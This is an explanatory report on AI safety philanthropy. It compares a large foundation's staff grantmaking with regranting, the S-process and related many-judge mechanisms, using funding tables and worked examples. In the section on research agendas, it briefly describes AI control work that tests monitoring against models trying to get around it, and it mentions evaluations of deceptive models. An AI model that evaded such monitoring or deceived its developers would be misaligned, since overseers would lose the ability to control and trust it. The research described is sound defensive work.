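# Regranting, the S-process and other many-judge funding in AI safety: do they widen exploration?

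## Who funds AI safety research, and what does it mean to spread the decisions over many judges?

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because people lose control of the systems they build. AI companies do some of it in-house. Nonprofit institutes, universities and independent researchers do much of the rest, and that work depends on grants. The staff of one foundation, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), choose the largest share of those grants. A few smaller funding mechanisms spread the decisions over many people instead. Some give individuals a budget to grant at their own discretion, and others combine the valuations of a dozen part-time judges. Supporters claim that these mechanisms back a wider range of research and drop failing work sooner.

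### How much money there is, and who decides on it

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a small grant platform, gives the fullest recent account of philanthropic funding for AI safety research. The estimates below date from 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who chooses the grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Its own staff |
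| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Its own staff |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Advisers, who mostly recommend grants to large donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Part-time recommenders |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Funders, and the part-time evaluators they trust |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Individual regrantors and donors |
| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Fund managers |
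| Six other funders | $55M | $281M | Mostly their own staff |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M | |

On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Both shares are rough, partly because funders give to one another, so some dollars appear in two rows. Coefficient's $409 million for 2025 also includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and without it the 2025 share is about 67%. The fall in 2026 depends partly on counting the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By November the foundation had published no list of its grants in this area, and without its row Coefficient's 2026 share would be 62%.

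AI safety funding is growing steeply. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reported committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It then committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. *Announcing Trace* puts all the AI safety funding that Manifund's staff could find since 2003 at $2.8 billion, some of it estimated. The sum expected for 2026 is about two-thirds of that.

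The mechanisms that spread decisions over many people are small by comparison. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons and Manifund together account for about 7% of the 2025 total and 6% of the 2026 total. Not quite all of that money goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classed 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round as AI work.

Counting organisations also overstates the number of independent sources of money. Coefficient's main source is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he tentatively pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is paying for the other $34 million of the Survival and Flourishing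 Fund's round and offered Lightcone Commons $10 million. Coefficient now has more donors than it used to. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, across all its causes.

Governments provide a smaller amount. DSIT, the British science and technology ministry, has budgeted £66 million for the UK AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. In the United States, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), the previous year's appropriation gave $55 million to AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) describes a plan to raise the centre's budget from a base of $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027.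 These budgets mostly pay for running the institutes themselves. Outside researchers can apply to the Alignment Project, through which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners have made 60 first-round grants from a £27 million pool that also includes money from companies and philanthropists.

### How the alternatives arose

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, started the Long-Term Future Fund in 2017. The fund's part-time managers specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects, and through 2024 they made 100 to 200 grants a year, worth $5–6 million in all. The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 and uses the S-process, in which several recommenders each state how much they would value giving more money to each applicant, and an algorithm lets them allocate in turn. In late 2021, Scott Alexander invited readers of his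 blog, Astral Codex Ten, to submit proposals for ACX Grants, which covered AI safety among many other subjects.

In regranting, a donor gives a budget to an individual, the regrantor, who alone chooses the grants. It began on a large scale in AI safety in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, financed by the people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, recruited regrantors. The programme ended when FTX went bankrupt that November. Manifund started regranting in 2023 and reports that its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, usually while working other jobs.

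In July 2026, Oliver Habryka, who had worked on the software behind the S-process, announced Lightcone Commons, which opens a version of that process to any funder willing to join. In August, EA Funds, the Centre for Effective Altruism's grantmaking arm, closed the Long-Term Future Fund and launched the Transformative AI Fund under one full-time head, Lowe Lundin. Several of the old fund's managers planned to keep making grants part-time, some through Lightcone Commons.

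### What "many judges" can mean

People use the phrase for three different arrangements, and the differences decide what a lone enthusiast can do.

The simplest way to spread decisions over many judges is to have several funders, each with its own money and able to approve a grant without asking the others. An applicant whom Coefficient turns down can go to Tallinn, and then to a donor with no connection to either.

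Delegated budgets divide one funder's money among several judges. Manifund's regrantors work this way, and recommenders in the S-process do too, through an algorithm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve recommenders in three tracks, all advising on Tallinn's money. The fund also lets around 40 people make speculation grants, which are fast awards made ahead of a round, from budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each.

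A committee merges its judges' votes. Suppose five judges score each proposal out of ten and fund any that averages six or more. A proposal with one nine and four threes averages 4.2 and fails, while one with five sixes passes. If each judge has a separate budget instead, the one who gave the first proposal a nine can fund it alone. But a judge can also fund a project that the other four were right to distrust.

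A single enthusiastic judge can therefore fund a project when judges have separate or delegated budgets, but not when their votes are combined. Even then, the judge can do so only if nobody else holds a veto. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) promised that the platform would give no funder or evaluator a way to block another's grant, though he kept the right to refuse to process a payment through the platform's own legal entities. In September 2026, the chief executive of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds acknowledged that some applications recommended by evaluators did not go forward.

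A large foundation can also spread decisions among its staff. Coefficient Giving has 43 staff on AI-focused grantmaking teams, and it says that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator who proposes it. Two people can therefore commit a great deal of money. They differ from regrantors less in the number of people who must approve a grant than in being full-time colleagues with one employer and a shared strategy. Whether that makes them choose differently is an empirical question.

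### Why exploration matters in a field that cannot keep score

Exploration is spending on options of uncertain value partly to learn whether they are good. For example, in October 2023 the Manifund regrantor Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's work on whether AI systems might be conscious, which was a cheap way to find out whether the subject would support a research programme. Exploitation is spending on the options that already look best. For example, Coefficient renewed its funding for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four.

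A research agenda is a line of work with its own problem, method and theory of how it would reduce risk from AI. For example, the laboratory Redwood Research pioneered AI control, which addresses the problem that a model may be working against its developers. Researchers design monitoring and restrictions, then test them against models that try to get around them. The theory is that developers could then get useful work from models they do not trust.

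A contrarian grant is one that most informed funders would have declined at the time. Habryka cites the Survival and Flourishing Fund's support for advocacy to give rivers legal rights as a sign of Tallinn's range. That support very probably counts as contrarian, although nobody polled the other funders. Unusual judges can also make grants that are not contrarian. In 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, after Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had already put in $2 million.

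The case for exploration starts with the difficulty of measuring success. AI safety work aims to prevent events that mostly have not happened, so funders cannot count the disasters their grants averted. Instead, they look at citations, adoption by AI companies and the grants a project attracts later. Later grants are a partly circular measure. For example, Manifund values its regrantors' $143,000 stake in the research group Timaeus at $7.6 million because Timaeus eventually merged with Resolution, an organisation to which Coefficient had awarded $160 million. This is good evidence that Coefficient, the largest funder, came to share the regrantors' opinion, but much weaker evidence that anyone is safer.

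When results cannot settle which agenda works, a funder who puts everything into the current favourite is relying on current opinion, which has changed a lot in this field. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a data-based history of the field, work on foundations and strategy falls from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rises to about 60%. Some of that shift must reflect learning, and some the arrival of systems on which people could run experiments. A funder who had backed only the leading approach of 2013 would have missed most of what the field now does.

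This argument has a limit, because exploration helps only if there is time to act on what it finds. The head of Coefficient's AI grantmaking thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. If so, there is a case for giving large sums now to the teams that already look strongest. Coefficient has moved in that direction, and most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. But it also explores. It recently approved $10 million towards an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation, and it has an open call for founders of new organisations. A comparison of funding arrangements should therefore look at how much exploration each produces for the money, and of what kind.

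### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Funders expect a great deal of new money, much of it from people who work at AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and four-time recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, points to employees who will be able to sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, from the team behind that grant database, predicts billions of dollars and too few people able to give them away well. Coefficient Giving is planning for a potential wave of donations but calls the size and timing unclear. The wave had not arrived as of July 2026, when the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time.

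New donors will have to decide whom to trust, and the habits they form now could persist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, fears that by default they will fund safe, easily explained choices or cautious regranting bodies that all make the same mistakes, leaving odd or small projects unfunded. Manifund argues that part-time regrantors can handle the growth in funding more easily than a foundation, which has to hire, train and manage staff. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, says staff time is its main constraint. Mowshowitz and Manifund both have a stake in this debate. Mowshowitz is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, where evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and Manifund made its argument while raising funds for its own programme. But Coefficient has conceded part of their case. While still called Open Philanthropy, it told prospective donors that the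 field's philanthropy was concentrated in it and Good Ventures, and that others could "correct our blind spots and make new bets."

### What would count as evidence

The diversity claim is that many judges fund more varied and more contrarian research than a large foundation would with the same money. The claim is stronger if their grants cover more research agendas per dollar, if they were the first to fund agendas that others later took up, or if they regularly back applicants whom larger funders had turned down. It is weaker if the recipients are mostly the same organisations that large foundations fund, or if the judges share so many friends and so much training and reading that a dozen of them choose as one would. A fair test has to compare grants of similar size, because a funder who splits $5 million into a hundred grants will cover more subjects than one who makes a single $5 million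 grant, whatever their taste. At least some of the grants also have to turn out well, since choosing proposals at random would produce plenty of variety.

One claim for many-judge funding is that failing work loses its money sooner when no single institution is committed to it. Evidence for this would be cases where funders looked at results and declined to renew, or where projects closed or returned money, earlier than happened with comparable projects under one large funder. A grant that simply runs out does not count, because many of these grants last only a few months and end regardless of the quality of the work. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* also reports that research directions seldom end completely and tend to be absorbed into other work or fade into the background, which makes it harder to tell when one has stopped.

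The two claims are also in tension. If one enthusiastic funder can start a project that all the others would refuse, one can also keep it going after the others have given up on it. Many funders will stop weak work quickly only if they check what earlier funding achieved, rather than each assuming that someone else has.

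## How does the S-process turn several people's judgments into grants?

The S-process lets one enthusiastic judge start a project, but the funder sets the budget and other judges can object. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch developed it with Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The S stands for "simulation". Judges and funders can see which grants their current opinions would produce and change those opinions before any money is paid out.

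### From application to grant

Almost every application that reaches a Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round has already won a speculation grant (over 95% of those evaluated in past rounds, according to SFF), so at least one person outside the panel has backed it. A recommender can also add an application without one, but SFF says this is rare. Recommenders must skim every application in the round, but they choose which ones to evaluate properly.

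For each project they evaluate, recommenders draw a marginal value function, a curve showing how much they value the next dollar to the project, depending on how much money it already has. The curve normally slopes down because a project spends its first money on what it needs most. A curve holds more information than a score out of ten because it can show that one project is excellent but needs only $50,000, while another is good but could use $2 million.

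An algorithm then works through the curves in turns (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). On each turn, it gives one recommender's next slice of money to whichever project is highest on that recommender's curves. That slice then counts toward the project's funding on everyone's curves. If one recommender has already given a project $40,000, the others start from the value of its 40,001st dollar, so they do not all pay for the same need.

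The result is a provisional table of grants, which the recommenders meet to debate. They choose what to discuss by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like. They then redraw their curves and the algorithm runs again, and this repeats until the curves become final at the end of the last meeting.

Funders draw a similar curve for each recommender, showing how much they value letting that person allocate another dollar. A funder might trust one recommender most with the first $500,000, then think a second recommender's best remaining idea is probably better than the first one's next. These curves determine how much money each recommender has to allocate.

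The funder can still change the outcome. In the second half of 2023, the process recommended $223,000 for Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Tallinn had already decided on his own to give the group $1 million, and the $1 million grant stood. Funders also shape the round before it starts. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) describes the priorities that Tallinn set for that year's applicants. They include "restrictive" work, such as liability laws and speed limits on training AI models, and "constructive" work, such as hardware that can shut itself down. Liron Shapira, a recommender in that round, sums up the philosophy as letting a thousand flowers bloom, though one donor's view of what matters still limits the range of projects.

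### A worked example

Suppose three recommenders, Ana, Ben and Carla, each have $30,000. All three value project P's first dollar at 6, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero when P has $150,000. Only Ana values project Q. She values its first dollar at 10, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $80,000. If P has received x thousand dollars and Q has received y thousand, everyone values P's next dollar at 6(1 − x/150), and Ana values Q's next dollar at 10(1 − y/80).

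When the recommenders take turns, Ana gives her whole $30,000 to Q. Even after that, she would value another dollar for Q at 6.25, which is more than she values the first dollar for P. Ben and Carla give all their money to P, so Q gets $30,000 and P gets $60,000.

Now suppose the fund averages the three curves and spends the $90,000 as if one person had drawn the result. Q's first dollar is worth only 3.33 on average, because two of the three values are zero. P gets everything until the value of its next dollar drops to 3.33, which takes about $66,700. The fund then divides the remaining $23,300 or so to keep the next dollar equally valuable for both projects, and Q ends up with about $11,400.

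A vote is harsher still. If a project needs an average first-dollar score of 5, Q fails with 3.33 and gets nothing.

| Rule | Project Q | Project P |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Averaging the curves | $11,400 | $78,600 |
| Vote with a pass mark of 5 | $0 | $90,000 |

Whether taking turns is better than averaging depends on how often people like Ana are right. Suppose everyone is right about P, and Q is either as good as Ana thinks or worthless. Taking turns then produces about 17% more value than averaging if she is right, and about 17% less if she is wrong. The gain is larger than the loss in absolute terms because there is more total value when Q is good, so taking turns is better on average if Ana is right more than about 44% of the time. That is a high bar for a project that two out of three colleagues consider worthless, although different curves would change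 the threshold.

The grants depend on how much the funder trusts each judge, as well as on the rule. If the funder lets Ana direct $60,000 and Ben and Carla $15,000 each, Q's grant rises to about $46,000. If the funder gives Ana no money to direct, Q gets nothing, however highly she rates it.

### How often one group of judges was enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it designed the process to favour projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and that its grants do not represent the group's average opinion. Recommenders who object to a grant can publicly disendorse it. The fund prints one asterisk beside the grant, or two if at least two people object, but this does not block the money. In 2025, a $667,000 recommendation for a company called Ovelle Bio received two asterisks, and $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology received one. No grants received asterisks in the second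 half of 2023. Public objections are therefore rare, though a recommender who merely thinks a grant is poor value has little reason to make one.

SFF's published table for 2025 allows a better test because the fund ran two of the rules from the example side by side. Alongside the twelve human recommenders, it used a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated judge whose curves are the average of everyone else's. The simulated judge directed $3.6 million of the $34.3 million that the fund recommended, spread across 31 of the 88 projects listed. Its three largest grants, to the research nonprofit FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, made up 42% of the money it directed.

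The human recommenders worked in three groups, which SFF calls tracks. Thirty of the 88 projects got money from only one track and nothing from the simulated average. Most of these grants were small, and together they came to $4.5 million, or 13% of the total. Each track has three or six members, so we can't tell from the table how many of the thirty projects had a single supporter. A zero from the simulated average also doesn't prove that recommenders disliked a project on average, since its limited budget went to projects that ranked higher. Still, the pattern fits the worked example's prediction that averaging concentrates money on a shorter list, while separate budgets add many smaller grants.

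One of SFF's rules has the opposite effect. In 2025 it began offering matching pledges, which pay out only when an organisation raises money elsewhere. Applicants who chose them got a boost from the algorithm, which counted the outside money they would have to raise. FAR AI, for example, accepted a pledge of $719,000 at 25 cents per outside dollar, so it had to raise about $2.9 million from other donors to collect the full amount. Matching pledges made up about $9.7 million of the 2025 total. SFF introduced them partly to make its grantees less dependent on it and to encourage new donors. But an unpopular project cannot easily raise matching money, so the boost helps applicants who already have other supporters.

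### Rounds, totals and tracks

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has grown from one $2 million round in 2019 to a main round of $63 million in 2026. The figures below up to 2024 are yearly totals of the rounds listed in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

| Year | Forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1–2M | $2.0M |
| 2020 | $3.3–4.5M | $5.4M |
| 2021 | $17–22M | $19.4M |
| 2022 | $13–18M | $18.1M |
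| 2023 | $19–31M | $42.3M |
| 2024 | $6–19M | $24.0M |
| 2025 | $10–20M | $34.9M |
| 2026, main round only | $14–28M | $63M |

The total from 2019 to 2025 is about $146 million. This includes $9.6 million in 2023 from Lightspeed Grants, a sister programme, and the 2025 matching pledges, some of which may never be paid.

SFF has granted more than the top of its forecast every year since 2023. The S-process makes this easy because recommenders who have drawn full curves have already ranked uses for additional money. A funder who likes the round's results can run the algorithm for more turns, whereas a committee that had approved a fixed list of grants would have to reconvene. The 2026 main round also gained a second funder, Moskovitz, after SFF had announced it with Tallinn alone.

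The three tracks have existed since at least 2024. Six recommenders sit on the Main Track. Three sit on the Freedom Track, which focuses on keeping AI from concentrating authority, and three on the Fairness Track, which focuses on using AI "to empower the disempowered". Applicants can flag their proposals for either specialised track, but every recommender can fund anything in the round. Reserving seats for people who care about problems that Main Track recommenders might neglect builds variety into the panel.

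Reserving seats does not guarantee money, though. For 2025, SFF expected the Freedom and Fairness tracks to direct $2–4 million each. The three Freedom recommenders directed $14.0 million (about $4.7 million per person), the three Fairness recommenders $1.8 million ($0.6 million per person), and the six Main Track recommenders $15.0 million ($2.5 million per person). Under the S-process, such gaps should come mostly from how far the funder chooses to defer to each recommender and, if so, Tallinn's trust in the recommenders affected the round more than the number of seats.

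The track names also describe the recommenders better than the grants. Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.1 million in 2025. The Freedom recommenders spent much of their money on general AI safety organisations. They gave $1.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, which got only $46,000 from the Main Track. SFF acknowledges that recommenders crossed track boundaries so often that the labels meant less than it had planned.

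The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) invites a new panel for each round and tells applicants that a different panel may see their work differently. But some recommenders return. Three of the six who agreed to be named in SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), Irene Solaiman, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, served again in 2025.

For 2026, SFF added three theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each has its own specialist recommenders and an expected $2–4 million of Tallinn's money, with results due by the end of November. SFF says it wants to fund work that may not have found support in its earlier rounds. Unlike the tracks, each theme round has a separate budget from the main round, so climate projects do not have to outscore AI projects on any recommender's curves.

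### Lightspeed Grants: smaller sums, often to individuals

SFF normally funds organisations. An independent researcher can apply only with a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that agrees to receive the money and take responsibility for it. In 2023 Lightspeed Grants used the same software to reach people this requirement tends to exclude. Lightspeed had its own recommenders, and Tallinn was its largest funder too.

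Lightspeed recommended 95 grants totaling $9.6 million. The median was about $55,000, compared with about $240,000 in SFF's 2025 round, and the smallest were $1,000 each. Lightspeed recommended $2,200 for a podcast on AI risk, $9,900 for one person's safety research and $60,000 for work on vegan nutrition. But not all the grants were for newcomers. The largest included $493,000 for the research group Orthogonal and $473,000 for FAR AI, which also received $404,000 from SFF in the same season.

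Because Lightspeed and SFF had similar applicants and the same main donor, Lightspeed decided its grant amounts first, and SFF entered them into its own round. The curves make this coordination simple. A recommender who values FAR AI's first $500,000 highly but its second $500,000 less only needs to know how much of the first Lightspeed is already providing.

### Lightcone Commons: many funders on one platform

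Habryka's Lightcone Commons keeps the core of the S-process but loosens most of the surrounding rules. Its evaluators, who do the job of SFF's recommenders, rank projects by priority and state how far down the list each additional dollar should go. Funders can do the same for projects or for evaluators they trust.

The platform's main addition is a rule that funders who want to support the same project share its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one funder has $1 million and wants to give a project as much as $100,000, while another has $3 million and wants to give it as much as $150,000. They split the first $100,000 into $25,000 and $75,000, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone. The rule applies only to the amount both want to give, so the more cautious funder's limit does not cap the project's total.

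Funders cannot veto, but they keep a weaker form of control over the round as a whole. Each must approve the final allocation of their own money, and when one makes a change, the others can respond. If they keep making changes without reaching agreement, Habryka can broker a compromise or remove a funder.

Lightcone Commons has also dropped the tracks, the requirement to attend meetings and the special treatment of matching pledges. Applications can compete on equal terms without a speculation grant. Donors with a special interest can still advertise for proposals, and in November the nonprofit Ought was sponsoring an Epistemics Fund this way. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* says that applicants' proposals will also go into the standard round.

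Donors pay the platform 3% on top of the evaluators' 2% fee, with lower rates for very large donors. At 2%, an evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000. Habryka estimates that the work takes at least 40–50 hours of preparation plus 20–30 hours for each quarterly round. The fee makes careful evaluation more realistic as a side job, but it also gives evaluators a financial reason to appeal to the funders with the most money, who may not want unusual advice. An evaluator with unusual tastes earns nothing until at least one funder shares those tastes or decides to trust them.

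Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, with recommendations by 22 October 2026. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced that the round's grants were decided and published a report on them. The round may have exceeded Habryka's forecast. Manifund estimated at the start of November that the platform would give $45 million in 2026, and the second round is not due to finish until January 2027. Unless that estimate includes a lot of money given outside the rounds, the first round distributed nearly double the top of Habryka's range.

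### Nine minutes per application

Mowshowitz, a recommender in four rounds, recalls in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) that in 2021 he struggled to find applications that deserved the money. By 2024 there were more good projects than he could investigate. He spent well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025, and says he still had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

In 2026 the panel faced more than 200 applications after SFF had filtered out those without an initial endorsement. Recommenders nominally spend 30 hours on a round, which works out to less than nine minutes per application, even with no time set aside for meetings. Mowshowitz says he consistently works longer than that, sometimes several times longer, and he already knew many of the 2026 applicants. He still felt very short of time and thought that the process "was clearly breaking down". He blames part of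 this on procedures that made recommenders return to every application several times without learning much.

SFF has a reasonable reply to the nine-minute figure. It asks recommenders to skim every application, but not to evaluate every one. The S-process needs only one person to study a project closely and draw a high curve for it. Twelve recommenders working 30 hours each have 360 hours, or a little under two hours per application if they divide the work perfectly. But they also have to attend meetings and do the skimming. The main round recommended $63 million, or about $175,000 per hour of recommenders' time at the nominal workload.

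The shortage of time matters especially for exploration. A recommender can judge a familiar organisation in nine minutes by checking whether anything has changed since last year. Judging a stranger with an unusual idea takes much longer, and a busy recommender may reasonably leave that applicant's curve at zero. The algorithm protects a minority opinion once a recommender has formed it, but it doesn't give recommenders more time to form one.

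Lightcone Commons deals with the problem by letting evaluators ignore most applications. A screening team reads and tags each one, and evaluators can stick to the subjects they know. Mowshowitz plans to leave out anything beyond his core interests by default, which should let him study the remaining applications more closely. However, an application outside every evaluator's specialism may be read only by the screeners, whereas SFF's tedious skimming rule at least puts each one before the whole panel. How much this matters depends on whether the platform recruits evaluators with truly different interests. Funders can bring their own evaluators, but Habryka personally selects the rest.

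The time pressure extends beyond the rounds. Mowshowitz had planned a new edition of his guide to nonprofits for 2026, based partly on what he learned as a recommender. In December, he told readers in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that he had not had time to update it, and instead described Lightcone Commons and a few top choices.

An SFF round takes about six to eight months, which Mowshowitz thinks is too slow for a field moving as fast as AI. Lightcone Commons partly addresses this complaint. It aims to recommend grants two months after each deadline and to run a round every three months.

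Mowshowitz also cites a critical post about the 2026 process by someone he calls Zack. He considers Zack's specific criticisms valid but remains positive overall. His concession is notable because he has taken part so often, though he is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, which presents itself as the improved version of the process.

### Can a recommender game the curves?

Mowshowitz complains that recommenders drawing marginal value functions were trying to answer many questions at once and to fit conflicting considerations into the value of a dollar. He sees no way to avoid this without making the process even more complicated. With so much to combine and no agreed way to draw a curve, nobody can easily check whether a recommender has drawn one honestly.

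The clearest temptation is to let others pay for projects that everyone wants. Suppose Ben and Carla have $30,000 each, and both value a shared project at 10 per dollar until it has the $40,000 it needs. Each also has a favourite project, which they value at 8 per dollar and the other considers worthless. If both are honest, they split the $40,000 and each has $10,000 left for a favourite. But if Ben pretends to see no value in the shared project, Carla spends her whole $30,000 on it and Ben gives his $30,000 to his favourite. The shared project ends up $10,000 short, but Ben does better by his own values than if he had been honest. Lying like this would shift the group's money from projects that several people want to projects that only one person wants, which would look like diversity to outsiders.

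Mowshowitz agrees that people can game the system to some extent, but says they cannot do it without making it obvious, which defeats the purpose. SFF's recommenders discuss their valuations with one another, and the funder sees those valuations and decides how much money each recommender can direct. If Ben alone saw no value in a project that everyone else liked, he would have to explain why, and Tallinn could cut his budget if the answer was weak. Mowshowitz has found SFF unusually good at getting people to cooperate and at shutting out those who do not. This is one participant's impression, and it fits blatant gaming better than mild gaming, because if Ben lowered his curve by only a fifth, it would look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

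Lightcone Commons will make this honesty harder to maintain. When SFF runs a round on Tallinn's money alone, as it did in 2025, a recommender who hides their interest in a project only changes where that money goes. On a platform with many donors, a funder who hides their interest can keep the money or spend it elsewhere while other donors pay for the project. Funders can see one another's priority rankings by default and revise their own when someone pulls back, so an abrupt withdrawal would be hard to miss, but a funder who understated their interest from the beginning would be much harder to catch.

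## How do regranting programmes, open platforms and small funds choose projects?

An S-process round requires a whole panel and takes months. Regranting programmes, open platforms and small funds use simpler rules, and the same proposal can succeed under one rule and fail under another. Suppose a recent graduate, Priya, wants $30,000 for six months of research. Her mentor, a well-known AI safety researcher, is excited about the project, but other experts find the proposal unremarkable. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave this kind of application as an example of one near its cut-off. Linch Zhang, one of its managers, thought a typical one would have just cleared the fund's bar before November 2022 and fallen a little short of the bar that replaced it.

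### The FTX Future Fund's hundred regrantors

If Priya's mentor is a regrantor, nobody else has to be excited about the project. The FTX Future Fund invited its first 21 regrantors in February 2022, according to its *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022). By April it had more than 100, each with between $100,000 and a few million dollars to give away. The fund set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial.

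Regrantors found the projects and dealt with the grantees directly. The fund's staff then screened each recommendation, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually answered within 72 hours. They took less than 24 hours to answer one regrantor, who had read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach, and recommended a grant so that Leach could work on biosecurity instead of taking a pending job at a law firm.

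Two of the fund's rules affected how unusual its grants were likely to be. Staff were less willing to approve money for organisations already supported by funders in effective altruism, the movement behind much of this philanthropy, which pushed regrantors towards new projects. But the fund also paid regrantors for their work, and part of that payment depended on whether the fund later backed projects they had started. This gave regrantors a reason to favour projects they thought staff would like.

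In June 2022 the FTX Future Fund (2022) compared regranting with its two other ways of making grants, an open call for applications and grants its staff identified themselves.

| Route | Grants | Total | Grants under $50,000 | Grants of $500,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 110 | 11 |
| Open call | 69 | $26M | 6 | 14 |
| Staff | 25 | $73M | 3 | 16 |

The staff were most excited about regranting. They said they would not have known about most of the projects otherwise, and that the projects seemed about as good as those from the other routes. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, not counting the time regrantors spent.

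The report is less encouraging about contrarian grants. Staff estimated that about 80% of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring much to the regrantor. This suggests that the regrantors mostly brought the fund new information and often had tastes close to the staff's. However, the 80% is a share of dollars, and 11 large grants account for $23 million of the $31 million. The 110 smallest grants total only about $2 million, so staff could have disagreed with nearly all of them without changing the figure much.

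The fund was also assessing its own programme, about ten weeks after most regrantors had joined, and said it was too early to tell whether the new projects were going well. It had a better test under way. It had also recruited more than 50 "grant recommenders", who could suggest grants but had no budget, and had partly randomised who took part in each version of the programme. The staff planned a more systematic review after the trial ended in October.

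FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's team resigned and said it was unlikely to be able to honour its commitments, as Kitco's *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) recounts. Some grantees had no funding. Others had received money but feared they would have to return it, and some tried to repay their grants before being ordered to. Having a hundred judges did not protect the grantees, because all the judges' budgets came from the same fortune.

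The programme's final size is uncertain. Manifund later wrote that the Future Fund had distributed about $100 million over the six months, but that may be the amount set aside for regranting rather than the amount regrantors spent. Fortune (2022) reported that the whole fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September, up from $132 million in June, so regrantors could hardly have given more than about $60 million by then.

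### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund copied the FTX model in July 2023 with 14 regrantors, who each had $50,000 to $400,000, or about $2 million in total. For 2025 it offered budgets of at least $100,000. The regrantors it announced included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Joel Becker of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities.

Manifund mostly avoids inviting people who already make grants or advise rich donors, because they can often fund a good project without Manifund's help. It made an exception for Aidan O'Gara, who works at Longview Philanthropy. Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000, and a Manifund budget lets him support small projects, or ones Longview might not want to endorse publicly.

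Manifund advises regrantors to make grants that are "local, small & fast". A local grant funds a project that the regrantor knows about through their own contacts and that larger funders have not yet seen. For example, Manifund was more excited about AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's grants to the researchers he mentored at the training programme MATS than about his grant to MATS itself.

Her mentor would write a public explanation of the grant. Manifund would check that the grant was legitimate, legal and in line with Manifund's mission, but would not assess the quality of the research. Manifund says urgent grants can reach a grantee's bank account less than a week after the recommendation. Large donors to the programme pay an extra 5% towards running costs.

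Manifund's dashboard *Where regrantors give* shows that 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects by July 2026. The grants totalled $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 each. In the cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026, half of the 146 grants were for about $6,000 or less, while ten grants of at least $50,000 made up roughly 40% of the money.

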